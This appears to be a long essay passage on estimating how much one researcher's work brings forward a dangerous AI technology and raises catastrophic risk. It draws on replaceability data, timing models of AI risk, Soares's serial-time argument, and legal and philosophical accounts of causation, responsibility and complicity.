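How far a project moves the date depends partly on when rivals would have finished the same work. Suppose a project finishes A in year 4, so that X arrives in year 10. If A would otherwise have taken until year 6, X would have arrived in year 12, and the project advanced it by two years. If a rival would have finished A in year 5, X would have arrived in year 11, and the advance is only one year. If the rival had an even chance of finishing in year 5, and A would otherwise have taken until year 6, the average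 advance is a year and a half.

Replaceability is the extent to which others would have done the same work, and how soon. Researchers often appeal to it, and the history of science seems to support them. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1963), says that historians have recorded thousands of such cases. They suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are paying attention to the problem. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also made the bolder claim that independent discovery is the rule, and that a discovery with a single author is usually one that others would have made if somebody hadn't got there first.

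However, Merton thought discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which were "still poorly identified". Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed, so they can't tell how many are needed to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem to avoid duplication, the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while. Some results also sat unread until somebody found them again, so a rival's paper wouldn't have replaced the researcher's work if nobody read it.

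The critical path method is itself a disputed case of simultaneous invention. The United States Navy's Polaris missile programme produced a very similar method, called PERT, at about the same time. Kelley and colleagues took this as a sign that any number of people might have invented theirs. But Smith, Sharma and Baecher (2020), in *PERT, CPM and the Tangled History of Network Scheduling*, point to personal and corporate links between the two teams. They think it likely that the critical path method came from PERT, and that its developers presented it as original so that nobody would suspect a leak from a secret programme. If they are right, the two methods were a single invention, and PERT is no evidence that someone else was about to invent the critical path method.

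### How often people duplicate research

Lists of famous coincidences can't show how common duplication is, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said that it had happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten is around 2.5% per project. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of important new technical terms first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, which Clancy thinks overstates the rate. Even if every formal dispute over who invented something first was a real case of duplication, only about 0.02% of United States patent applications were affected.

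The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They have to upload their results to a shared database, which keeps the results hidden until publication. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these records to identify teams that had finished the same protein, or a very similar one, without knowing about each other. About 5% of the 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017 were in such a race.

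In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team caught up, uploaded its structure a week before the Leiden team, and published in June 2013. The Leiden team's structure came out in August. Without the Irvine team, biologists would have had essentially the same result about two months later.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to be scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the real figure was about 3%. So a researcher who says "somebody else was about to publish this" is probably sincere but often wrong. But these races include only teams that finished within months of each other. They leave out rivals who would have needed another two years, which may still be soon enough to matter.

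To estimate delay from duplication, Clancy supposes that a researcher drops an idea and that somebody else has a small, constant chance of publishing it each year. If that chance is 2% to 3%, the probability that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. If it is 10%, the probability is 12%.

The same arithmetic works on the running example. Suppose the reliability researcher finishes D in year 7, and that without this person somebody else would have had a fixed chance of finding it in each later year:

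| Chance per year that somebody else finds D | Average wait for D | Average delay to X |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 years | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.2 years |

The delays to X are much shorter than the waits for D. The first three years of waiting do not delay X, because D has three years of slack, and after six years the builders can use E instead. Even an almost irreplaceable researcher can therefore move the date by less than three years.

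### Which work is replaceable

Whether to use 2.5% or 50% matters a lot, and depends mostly on how many people can see that the result is worth having. In structural biology, proteins that looked likely to attract many citations drew far more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that the main lines of work in science and technology have plenty of built-in redundancy, but the smaller ones don't.

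Periods of isolation are consistent with this. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides largely stopped reading each other's work, and the topics they published on diverged more each year. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stumped by a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When the Cold War ended, he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

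If a company is openly waiting for a reliability method before it can sell a powerful agent, many people will be looking for one, and whoever finds it first probably brings the agent forward by months. If an obscure result turns out ten years later to be what everybody needed, its author may have moved the date by years, because few others were working on it. This makes contributions hard to judge at the time, since the work that moves the date furthest may be work that nobody would then have placed on the dependency graph.

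Valuable work can also be hard for rivals to copy. Everyone in the computer industry knows how valuable the most advanced chip-printing machines are, yet one Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on them. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous and surprisingly hard to copy, and Nielsen guesses that copying it might take well over a decade. The idea is public, but the engineering is difficult. Anyone estimating how far a piece of work moves the date should therefore ask both whether a rival would want to do it and whether a rival could.

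Rivals also affect each other's speed. Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school, reports that structural biologists in the most competitive races uploaded their findings two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, but did significantly lower-quality work. Someone who joins a race and loses may therefore still bring the result forward by making the winner hurry. If the result is a reliability method, the hurry might also lower the method's quality.

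### AI research agents

These figures describe research that people did before AI agents could do much of it. There is little direct evidence yet on how agents change the time it takes for somebody else to make a discovery, but the arithmetic gives some idea. If agents allow ten times as many independent attempts at each problem, a 2.5% annual chance of discovery becomes about 22%, and the average wait drops from 40 years to about four and a half. In the running example, losing the reliability researcher would then delay X by 1.1 years on average instead of 2.7.

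The effect might be largest on the neglected branches. People avoid obscure problems partly because a project can take years of somebody's career, and less is lost when an agent spends the time instead. But many attempts add much only if they are independent. A thousand copies of one model may all overlook the same idea, which would make them closer to one attempt than to a thousand.

Agents would change the durations too, and probably not evenly. If they halve the time for training (B) and reliability research (D) but can't speed up construction of the data centre, X arrives in year 10 and D has four and a half years of slack instead of three. If they speed up construction and training but the reliability method needs years of trials with real users, D becomes critical. Faster research therefore makes most researchers easier to replace, but it can put a few on the critical path, so not all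 of them will necessarily matter less.

### "It will be invented anyway"

Some people think this estimating is pointless because a feasible technology will arrive whatever any one researcher does. The most careful version of this idea is the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom (2009) conjectures in *The Future of Humanity* that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If they neglect the direct way of getting a capability, they may find an indirect way, or general progress may make the direct way so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

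Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be possible in principle but too difficult to reach even after endless effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could develop, while research continues elsewhere. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds the conjecture plausible partly because it takes only one developer. If many groups could each build something harmful and each might misjudge it, the chance that none goes ahead shrinks as the number of groups grows. Nielsen gives more weight to the obstacles, and finds it plausible that public opposition held back some kinds of nuclear technology largely by making them expensive to develop.

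Even if the conjecture is true, it is equally compatible with a technology arriving next month or in three centuries. It held for Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating machine, but only after about 170 years. Babbage designed the machine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the workshops of his own time could probably have made the parts. Sandberg also thinks that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, though both had a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget.

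Bostrom accepts that people can change when a technology arrives, and differential technological development depends on this. So "it would have been invented anyway" is an incomplete defence without a date. The defence is good if the invention would have been made within a month anyway, but if it would have taken another thirty years, the researcher may have brought the technology forward by up to thirty years, unless slack or another route would have made up the difference.

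Whether an earlier date is worse is a separate question, but the date could matter even for something inevitable. Sandberg notes that there is no strong reason people had to begin long sea voyages before inventing vaccines. If vaccines had come first, Europeans would still have reached the Americas eventually, without setting off the epidemics that followed.

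## Judging whether an earlier date raises the risk

The number of years by which X is brought forward is not enough to work out the change in the probability of a catastrophe. In the version of the running example with uncertain durations, a faster data centre brought X forward by 1.4 years on average. Whether that makes a catastrophe more likely depends on what people would have done with the 1.4 years and on the dangers they would have faced while they waited.

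### State risk and step risk

Bostrom separated two kinds of danger in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition, and step risk comes from the transition to a new one. A town below a cracked dam faces a state risk every year, and engineers who replace the dam create a step risk when they divert the river. Another year of planning might make the diversion safer, but it would also expose the town to another year of state risk.

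For the AI agent, the state risk of waiting includes the chance of a pandemic or nuclear war that a capable and well-controlled agent would have helped people prevent. The step risk is the chance that releasing the agent causes a catastrophe. Waiting reduces the step risk only if somebody uses the time, for example to test the agent or set up a regulator.

```
change in risk from arriving a year earlier
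    =  cut in step risk that the year would have brought
     - state risk that the year would have added
```

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of waiting adds 0.1 percentage points of state risk and a year of preparation cuts the step risk by 0.4 points. If X arrives a year earlier, the probability of catastrophe rises by 0.3 points on net, so an advance of 1.4 years raises it by 0.42 points. Shortening development of the reliability method by two years brought X forward by only 0.6 years on average, which would add 0.18 points.

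If a year of preparation cuts the step risk by only 0.05 points, arriving a year earlier lowers the total risk by 0.05 points instead of raising it, and an advance of 1.4 years lowers it by 0.07. The research and the advance are the same as before, so a critic and a defender can agree on both and still disagree about whether the research raises the risk.

This calculation assumes that X ends the state risk. If the 0.1 points a year continue after the release, releasing X early doesn't avoid them, and each year of advance adds the full 0.4 points. If X creates a new, lasting danger, each year of advance adds more than that, because people live with the danger for longer.

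The calculation also assumes that every year of preparation is worth the same. Suppose most of the benefit comes from a treaty that takes effect in year 11. Bringing X forward from year 12 to year 10 is then much worse than bringing it forward from year 15 to year 13, although both are two-year advances. The average advance doesn't reflect this difference, so the judge has to work out the risk in each scenario and average the risks.

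### How much a delay is worth

The hardest number to find is the 0.4, the amount of danger that a year of preparation removes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model of an AI company around this unknown. In the model, state risk comes from operating the company's current AI, and step risk comes from each gain in capabilities. A company that slows down takes the same steps over more months. It therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk where it was, unless safety research has made progress in the meantime. Gan's rule for a short delay is:

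```
value of a month's delay
    =  rate at which research removes later danger x danger still ahead
     - danger of standing still for a month
```

Gan applied the rule to a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, developers take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe along the way is 75%. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.386. At the start, research removes later danger at a rate of 8.6% a month, while standing still adds only 0.002 to H each month. A month's delay therefore lowers H by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which reduces the probability of catastrophe by roughly three percentage points.

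The value of an extra month falls as development proceeds and turns negative just before month 16. By then the current AI is already dangerous to operate, and little future danger remains for new safety knowledge to reduce. So in this scenario, saving an early month raises the risk, but saving one of the last months lowers it.

That pattern depends on early safety research staying useful. In another version, Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive as AI advances, and that half of the early knowledge no longer applies to the final systems. The best time to start a year-long pause then moves from the beginning to month 9. Under either assumption alone, waiting for the best moment is barely better than pausing at the start.

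The form of the rule is more useful for judging the risk than its numbers are. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, as Gan acknowledges, and 0.086 is the value that makes the model match another of the forecasters' judgements.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation or while waiting for a better surgeon. He credits the simplest version of this trade-off to a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background danger of waiting. For example, if a launch has a 90% chance of going well and that chance is rising by 0.9 percentage points a year, safety is improving by 1% a year. Waiting then lowers the total risk as long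 as the background danger is below 1% a year.

Bostrom also counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life of people now alive as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. This calculation, which deliberately leaves out future generations, addresses whether an earlier date is worth the risk to existing people. It doesn't show that an earlier date makes catastrophe less likely. Anyone judging catastrophic risk should weigh ordinary deaths separately from the state risk.

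### Soares on serial time

Many AI researchers grant that their work advances capabilities but say that it must be good on balance because it advances alignment more. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks that most research defended this way does more harm than good, because some alignment work takes a long time no matter how many people work on it.

Soares's toy model supposes that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are parallel, meaning that they split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are serial. They form four pieces that different people can work on at the same time, but each piece takes at least 25 years because every stage builds on the one before.

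The serial work takes 25 years in the model, so it finishes with a year to spare if AGI is 26 years away. If somebody completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years in the process, AGI arrives in year 24, a year before the serial work is done. That is fatal in the model, even though the trade looks excellent for alignment when measured in person-years.

Soares expects the serial part to be theoretical, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. In Soares's reading of the history of science, a field often builds up around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation replaces them, and a field that has to go through this three times can't finish in five years. Observing how present-day models behave is at the parallel end. The reliability researcher, who runs the same agent on the same tasks and compares the results, would therefore be using up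 serial time, which is scarcer, to get more parallel work done.

The model's result depends heavily on the choice of 26 years for AGI's arrival. If AGI would have come in year 40, losing two years does no harm, and if it would have come in year 20, the serial work would not have been ready anyway. When the date is uncertain, the harm from losing two years is the chance that they decide whether the work is ready in time. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The serial work is then ready in time with probability 62.5%, which drops to 57.5% if the whole range shifts two years earlier.

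Losing five percentage points is serious, but success also requires the parallel work. If others had only an 80% chance of finishing it in time, the probability of both parts being ready would be 0.625 × 0.8, or 50%. With the trade, it is 57.5%. On these numbers, the trade is bad only if others were more than 92% likely to finish the parallel work anyway. The conclusion depends on serial work being the bottleneck, as Soares is confident it is.

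One commenter asked whether building AGI also has serial and parallel parts. If it does, a researcher who speeds up only the parallel part of capabilities research might barely change when AGI arrives, just as speeding up a job with slack in its schedule doesn't get a chemical plant built any sooner. The commenter suspected that Soares sees few serial steps left on the way to AGI, in which case researchers could take little reassurance from the objection.

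Another commenter wanted Soares to say how much a given piece of work matters, since nearly everything people do affects the date a little and other effects are often larger. This commenter cared more about the time between people understanding roughly what AGI will look like and AGI becoming strongly superhuman. They guessed that each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. A third person replied that there would probably be no such period, because people would build superintelligence before they understood it.

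The most direct challenge came from a commenter who doubted that a deep theory was needed. They thought a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for systems around human level, and that people could use those systems to help align the next ones. This approach works as long as the craft stays ahead of capabilities. It would also undermine the 25-year figure, which is based on humans doing the thinking. If AI can do years of conceptual work in weeks, the serial work takes less calendar time, but the same AI would probably speed up capabilities research too.

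Soares doesn't oppose all work that might advance capabilities. He is more positive about theoretical research with a small chance of doing so, partly because more of its benefit is serial, meaning that it comes from work that has to be done in sequence. The objection to comparing a project's alignment progress with its capabilities progress still seems right to me. It matters little that a project produces twice as much alignment as capabilities if the remaining alignment work needed the time that was lost.

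### Research that needs something to study

In Soares's model, people can start alignment work whenever they like. The online post *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* argues instead that nobody can align AGI without knowing how AGI works, so safety research needs advanced systems to study. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, ran experiments that required language models. If developers had invented these models later and then moved quickly to AGI, Redwood would have had less time for this work.

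A commenter on Soares's model gave a similar example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. People can mostly make sense of the features inside larger networks trained on photographs, but not those inside small networks trained on handwritten digits.

One reply to the post compares two futures. In the first, researchers have ten years before AGI but get only the last two to study the kind of system that will become AGI. In the second, they have six years and can study that kind of system throughout. The second could well be safer, although AGI arrives four years earlier.

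But speeding up capabilities research produces the second future only if it makes development more gradual. Another commenter pointed out that bringing every stage forward by the same number of years has the same effect as putting all the safety researchers to sleep for that long. They lose the work they would have done in those years and gain nothing at the end. Others objected that most capabilities work doesn't try to explain how AI works, and that language models already give safety researchers plenty to study.

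The running example shows both cases. Suppose the reliability method (D) is slow and takes 13 years. The trained model exists from year 10 and X arrives in year 15, so safety researchers have five years to study the model before its release. Finishing the data centre two years sooner gives them seven years with the model, and X still arrives in year 15. Finishing the reliability method two years sooner moves X to year 13 and gives them only three. If the method is fast instead, finishing the data centre two years sooner brings both the model and X forward by two years. Researchers still have two years with the model, but two fewer years in total before X.

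The claim that safety research needs advanced systems is a better argument for early steps on the path than for late ones. Consistent with this, Bostrom finds that for many of the values tested, the best plan is to move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly before full deployment. The reliability researcher's work shortens that pause. But people would want to use the pause partly to make the agent reliable, and banning reliability work during it would waste much of its value.

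### Results about progress as a whole

Some economists argue that faster progress makes long-run survival more likely. In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the world's level of technology. Faster progress takes the world through the same levels but shortens the time spent at each. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years, the total risk is just under 10%. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is just under 5%.

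In this model, the benefit of a temporary burst of speed depends on whether the yearly risk eventually falls far enough for the world to become safe. If it does, the burst helps the world reach safety sooner. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the long run, with or without the burst. Stopping forever also makes catastrophe certain, because some risk remains every year.

In a second model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner spends more on safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. It falls fast enough for long-run survival only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly as people get richer. With a present risk of about 0.1% a year, the model gives a 65% chance of survival from now on, and a sudden leap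 ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Those two models contain only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk from development itself, which corresponds to step risk. They assume that yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time the world spends at each level. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk, and if ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles it. If a planner responds well, faster progress is safe for a wider range of ζ, but not for every value.

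None of this shows that speeding up one technology is safe, because the main result is about a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which everything that affects the risk moves forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample for uneven progress. In it, the yearly risk is the danger of current technology multiplied by a factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², because safety policies and tools improve with time, t, regardless of technological progress. If the danger grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the world survives with probability e^(−2), about 14%. If faster research makes the danger grow as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

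A single step on a dependency path usually resembles the counterexample more than the main result. A reliability method may make a powerful agent available months earlier without bringing forward the regulators, vaccines or international agreements that would limit the damage. The main result also assumes that governments respond to danger roughly as they should. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that other researchers think the actual response is far from that, and don't offer their model as an argument against regulating risky technologies.

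Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is still a useful warning against assuming that delay is safe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high, because dangerous technology already exists and people remain exposed to it if growth stops. For one technology, this exposure corresponds to the state risk in the formula above.

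In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if every kind of progress, from science to moral norms, moves forward by a year. The answer depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end has a fixed date, as it would if an asteroid caused it, people skip a year at today's quality of life and get an extra year at the much better quality of the final period. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a technology that inevitably kills everyone soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year sooner, so people skip a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

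In Ord's second case, advancing progress doesn't raise the risk, because humanity was going to end that way regardless. It still does harm, because the end comes sooner and people have less time to live well. Looking only at the probability of catastrophe can therefore miss part of the harm of an earlier date.

Ord's argument is also about advancing all progress together, and advancing a single step on the path to the fatal technology could do more harm. Suppose the quality of life rises from 1 today to 5 just before the end. If all progress comes a year sooner, people in effect lose a year at 1. If only the fatal technology comes a year sooner, everything else stays on its old schedule, so people lose the last year, at nearly 5. Ord calls advancing only some kinds of progress a different intervention, and adds that if advancing everything is bad while advancing some parts is good, then advancing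 the rest is likely to be even worse.

### Counting paths to alignment and capabilities

Many steps lead to both protection and danger. The reliability method, for example, might be used in both the powerful agent and monitoring systems that warn people when an agent misbehaves. One proposal, written in response to an essay by Nielsen, is to judge such work by counting paths, without using dates. A path is a result that was good enough to get a name and that somebody then used in later research or a real system.

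The proposal uses an imaginary discovery called "schlokking", a behaviour that interpretability researchers find inside a model. One later paper explores schlokking further and another uses it to predict a model's outputs, and these count as two paths to alignment. A third paper uses it to cut training time and a fourth finds a design that produces the behaviour faster, and these count as two paths to capabilities. The ratio of alignment paths to capabilities paths is therefore 1:1.

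The judge then compares this ratio with the ratio for all research so far. The proposal's author guesses that the true figure is about 1:100 but uses a more optimistic 1:10 for illustration. At 1:10, a research programme that produces one alignment path for every nine capabilities paths counts as a net gain, because it improves the overall ratio. The author admits that this standard is very permissive, but argues that a field with hardly any ways to make progress on alignment should not turn new ones down.

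The method makes people look for actual uses of a result in both alignment and capabilities. But research can improve the ratio between the two without reducing the risk. Suppose the field has 100 alignment paths and 1,000 capabilities paths, and a hundred programmes each add one alignment path and nine capabilities paths. The totals become 200 and 1,900. The ratio improves from 1:10 to 1:9.5, while the number of ways to advance capabilities nearly doubles. The rule also becomes more lenient as the situation gets worse. If there are already a hundred capabilities paths for every alignment path, a programme that adds 99 capabilities paths and one alignment path still passes.

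The path-counting method ignores time, quality and probability, as its author acknowledges. Ignoring time matters because, in Soares's model, an alignment path that needs 25 years of serial work may be worth nothing if the capabilities paths bring AGI forward by two years. Ignoring quality means that a minor product improvement counts the same as the last missing prerequisite for a dangerous agent. The author suggests giving important paths more weight, for instance by counting a result twice if two major AI companies adopt it. Ignoring probability means that a path that might lead nowhere counts as much as one that almost certainly works. The author also suggests giving a range of possible path counts, which would show some of that uncertainty but not the probability of a catastrophe.

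Converting the paths into dates and risks deals with these faults better, although it takes more guesswork. Suppose the reliability method brings X forward by 0.6 years, which adds 0.18 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, as before. It also brings the monitoring systems forward by a year, which lowers that probability by 0.2 points. On balance, the work lowers the risk by 0.02 points.

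If the monitoring systems also need a law that gives them access to the companies' agents, the method might bring them forward by only half a year. The benefit then drops to 0.1 points, and the same work raises the risk by 0.08 points. Path counting gives 1:1 in both cases. To distinguish them, the judge also needs a dependency graph for the protective technology, including its slack, and must consider which technology arrives first. This last problem is especially acute for brain emulation.

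## Deciding what responsibility the researcher bears

A judge who has established that the reliability method brought X forward by 0.6 years on average and added 0.18 percentage points of risk would still have to decide how much blame its inventor would deserve for a catastrophe. Courts face a similar problem when several people's acts lead to one injury, and they treat causing a harm and being to blame for it as separate matters.

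### Whether the work was a cause

Under the but-for test, an act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American law. People like it because it identifies acts that made a difference.

Whether something passes this test depends on how the judge describes the outcome. With the fixed durations used earlier, the builders get X in year 12 by the route that includes the reliability method (D), and would get it in year 15 by the alternative (E). D fails if the outcome is that somebody builds X, because E would have produced X anyway, but it passes if the outcome is that X arrives in year 12. Some courts require a cause to make its effect happen sooner, and D counts under that rule because it brought X forward by three years. But suppose another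 team would have finished the same method in year 9. The trained model isn't ready until year 10, so X would still have arrived in year 12, and under this rule the researcher didn't cause it.

The test also requires the judge to know what would have happened without the act. If someone destroys a tug's life preserver and a crewman then drowns, the judge must decide whether anybody would have thrown the preserver in time and far enough. Courts sometimes avoid this difficulty by asking whether the harm would have been less likely without the act. That version suits catastrophic risk because people usually have to judge research before any catastrophe has happened.

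The but-for test has a more serious problem when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Preventing either fire alone would not have saved the house, so the test implies that neither fire caused the damage, a conclusion courts reject.

The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this problem. An act is a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome. Each fire belongs to such a set, so each is a cause. In the running example, A, B, D and F were together enough for X, but A, B and F were not enough without D. D is therefore a cause of X, even if a rival would have supplied it in year 9 and even though finishing it two years sooner did not change any dates. *The Counterfactual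 NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that Wright calls this weak necessity because D has to be necessary only within one sufficient set, even if there are others. A fire that reaches the house after it has burned down is not a cause, and neither is E if it is still unfinished when X occurs.

The NESS test has its own difficulties. One is that "enough" is hard to define when the outcome depends on people's decisions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports the criticism that reliable causal generalisations are virtually confined to inorganic physical processes. A, B, D and F may be enough for a working product, but the company's board must also vote to release it, and no known law predicts how a board will vote. Another difficulty is that the test counts a cause of a cause as a cause. The data centre (A) is a cause of X because it made the training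 (B) possible. By the same reasoning, whoever taught the data centre's engineers is also a cause of X.

*Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) separates causation from legal responsibility and from the question of who finally pays. The NESS test is best understood as a precise test of involvement, and passing it does not by itself make a researcher blameworthy.

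Anglo-American law also protects people from liability for a harm that their act made less likely, even if the harm would not have happened without that act. Suppose the reliable agent lowered the probability of catastrophe by keeping a more careless company out of the market, but then caused a catastrophe anyway. The researcher's work would be one of the causes, but it would still have been a reasonable choice because it lowered the risk.

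### How much the work mattered

Both tests give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number instead:

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

An act that was a cause scores 1/(k + 1) for responsibility, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the act to be decisive. An act that was not a cause scores 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's voters was already decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the result was 11 to 0, five other people would have had to switch before any one vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

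The data centre's score for X depends on what other people did:

| What happened | k | Score for each builder of A |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody completed E | 0 | 1 |
| Somebody also completed E | 1 | 1/2 |
| Nobody completed E, but three laboratories each did A | 2 | 1/3 |

In the second case, A becomes decisive once E is removed. In the third, one laboratory would have been decisive only if the other two had not done A. The reliability method's score is the same as the data centre's in the first two cases, but in the third it is still 1 because only one person supplied D.

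Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches the way people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. But the scores are not shares of a fixed total. If nobody completed E, then A, B, D and F each score 1, for a total of 4. Someone who hears that the reliability researcher has "a responsibility of 1" may wrongly conclude that the executives have none.

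The score can also depend on how the judge models the events. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy scores 1 if the judge allows that Billy might throw and miss, and 1/2 if the judge rules that out because Billy never misses. Similarly, if E was finished just after the longer route produced X, the data centre scores 1 if the judge allows that E might have been finished but not worked, and 1/2 if the judge rules that out.

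*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the measure considers only the smallest group that could have changed the outcome, and not how many such groups a person belongs to. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Applied to the running example, the calculation assumes that both routes would succeed unless teams held back their work, and it considers every order in which the five teams could do so one by one. In each order, one team's decision is the one that prevents X, and a team's share is the fraction of orders in which that happens. Preventing X takes the E team plus any one of the others, so the E team's share is 80% and A, B, D and F get 5% each, although all five score 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Unlike those scores, the shares add up to 100%, but they describe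 who had the most power to prevent X, and the team with the most power may not have known that X was dangerous.

Chockler and Halpern handle ignorance separately, by defining blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect before acting. In a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one has live bullets and nobody knows who. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Suppose the reliability researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that only the route through D will work, a 20% chance that both routes will, and a 20% chance that nobody will ever build X. The researcher's blame for X is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.7.

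This is blame for the technology, and blame for a catastrophe would be much lower if a catastrophe is unlikely. Blame also depends on whose beliefs the judge uses. A doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects is blameless by their own beliefs, but may deserve a lot of blame by the beliefs a competent doctor would have had. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, though they accept that moral judgements need both.

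### Taking part in other people's wrongs

Some philosophers think a person can be to blame for a harm even if their act alone made no difference to it. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, neither shooter alone changed whether the victim died, but together they killed the victim. Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that bystanders would not be included.

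If both routes to X succeeded, the reliability researcher and the E team form such a group, because X would not exist if both had held back. Chockler and Halpern's measure uses a very similar count, in which k + 1 is the size of the smallest such group that includes the person. Parfit uses the group for a different purpose, which is to show that members such as the researcher and the E team can't escape responsibility by pointing to each other.

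Christopher Kutz instead bases complicity on intention. He holds that a person who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for it, "independently of the actual difference I make". The person must intend to do their part in something shared, as when one friend buys wine and another cheese for a picnic. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* applies this to the crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War. One crew member may not have changed the number of deaths, but still has a lasting moral connection to them that someone at home in Iowa does not. That connection calls for responses such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace, so being accountable need not mean being punished.

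Two of Kutz's cases, described in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018), come close to the reliability researcher's position. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that the company also uses them to make land mines. In the other, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department is funding and will probably use in weapons. Kutz thinks both are complicit. Miriam says she only works in the lab, but Kutz thinks her work makes sense only as part of the funder's project.

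Pauer-Studer objects that this argument relies too much on psychology. Kutz thinks that people like Miriam cannot really sustain such a narrow view of their own work, but some people can rationalise almost anything without feeling any tension. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the rules and aims of their institution. This seems a better test for researchers. Someone on the company's reliability team may sincerely say "I only prevent accidents", but that description is hard to defend if the launch schedule determines the team's targets. An academic who publishes the same method for anyone to use is not taking part in the launch in this sense, although funding from the company might change that.

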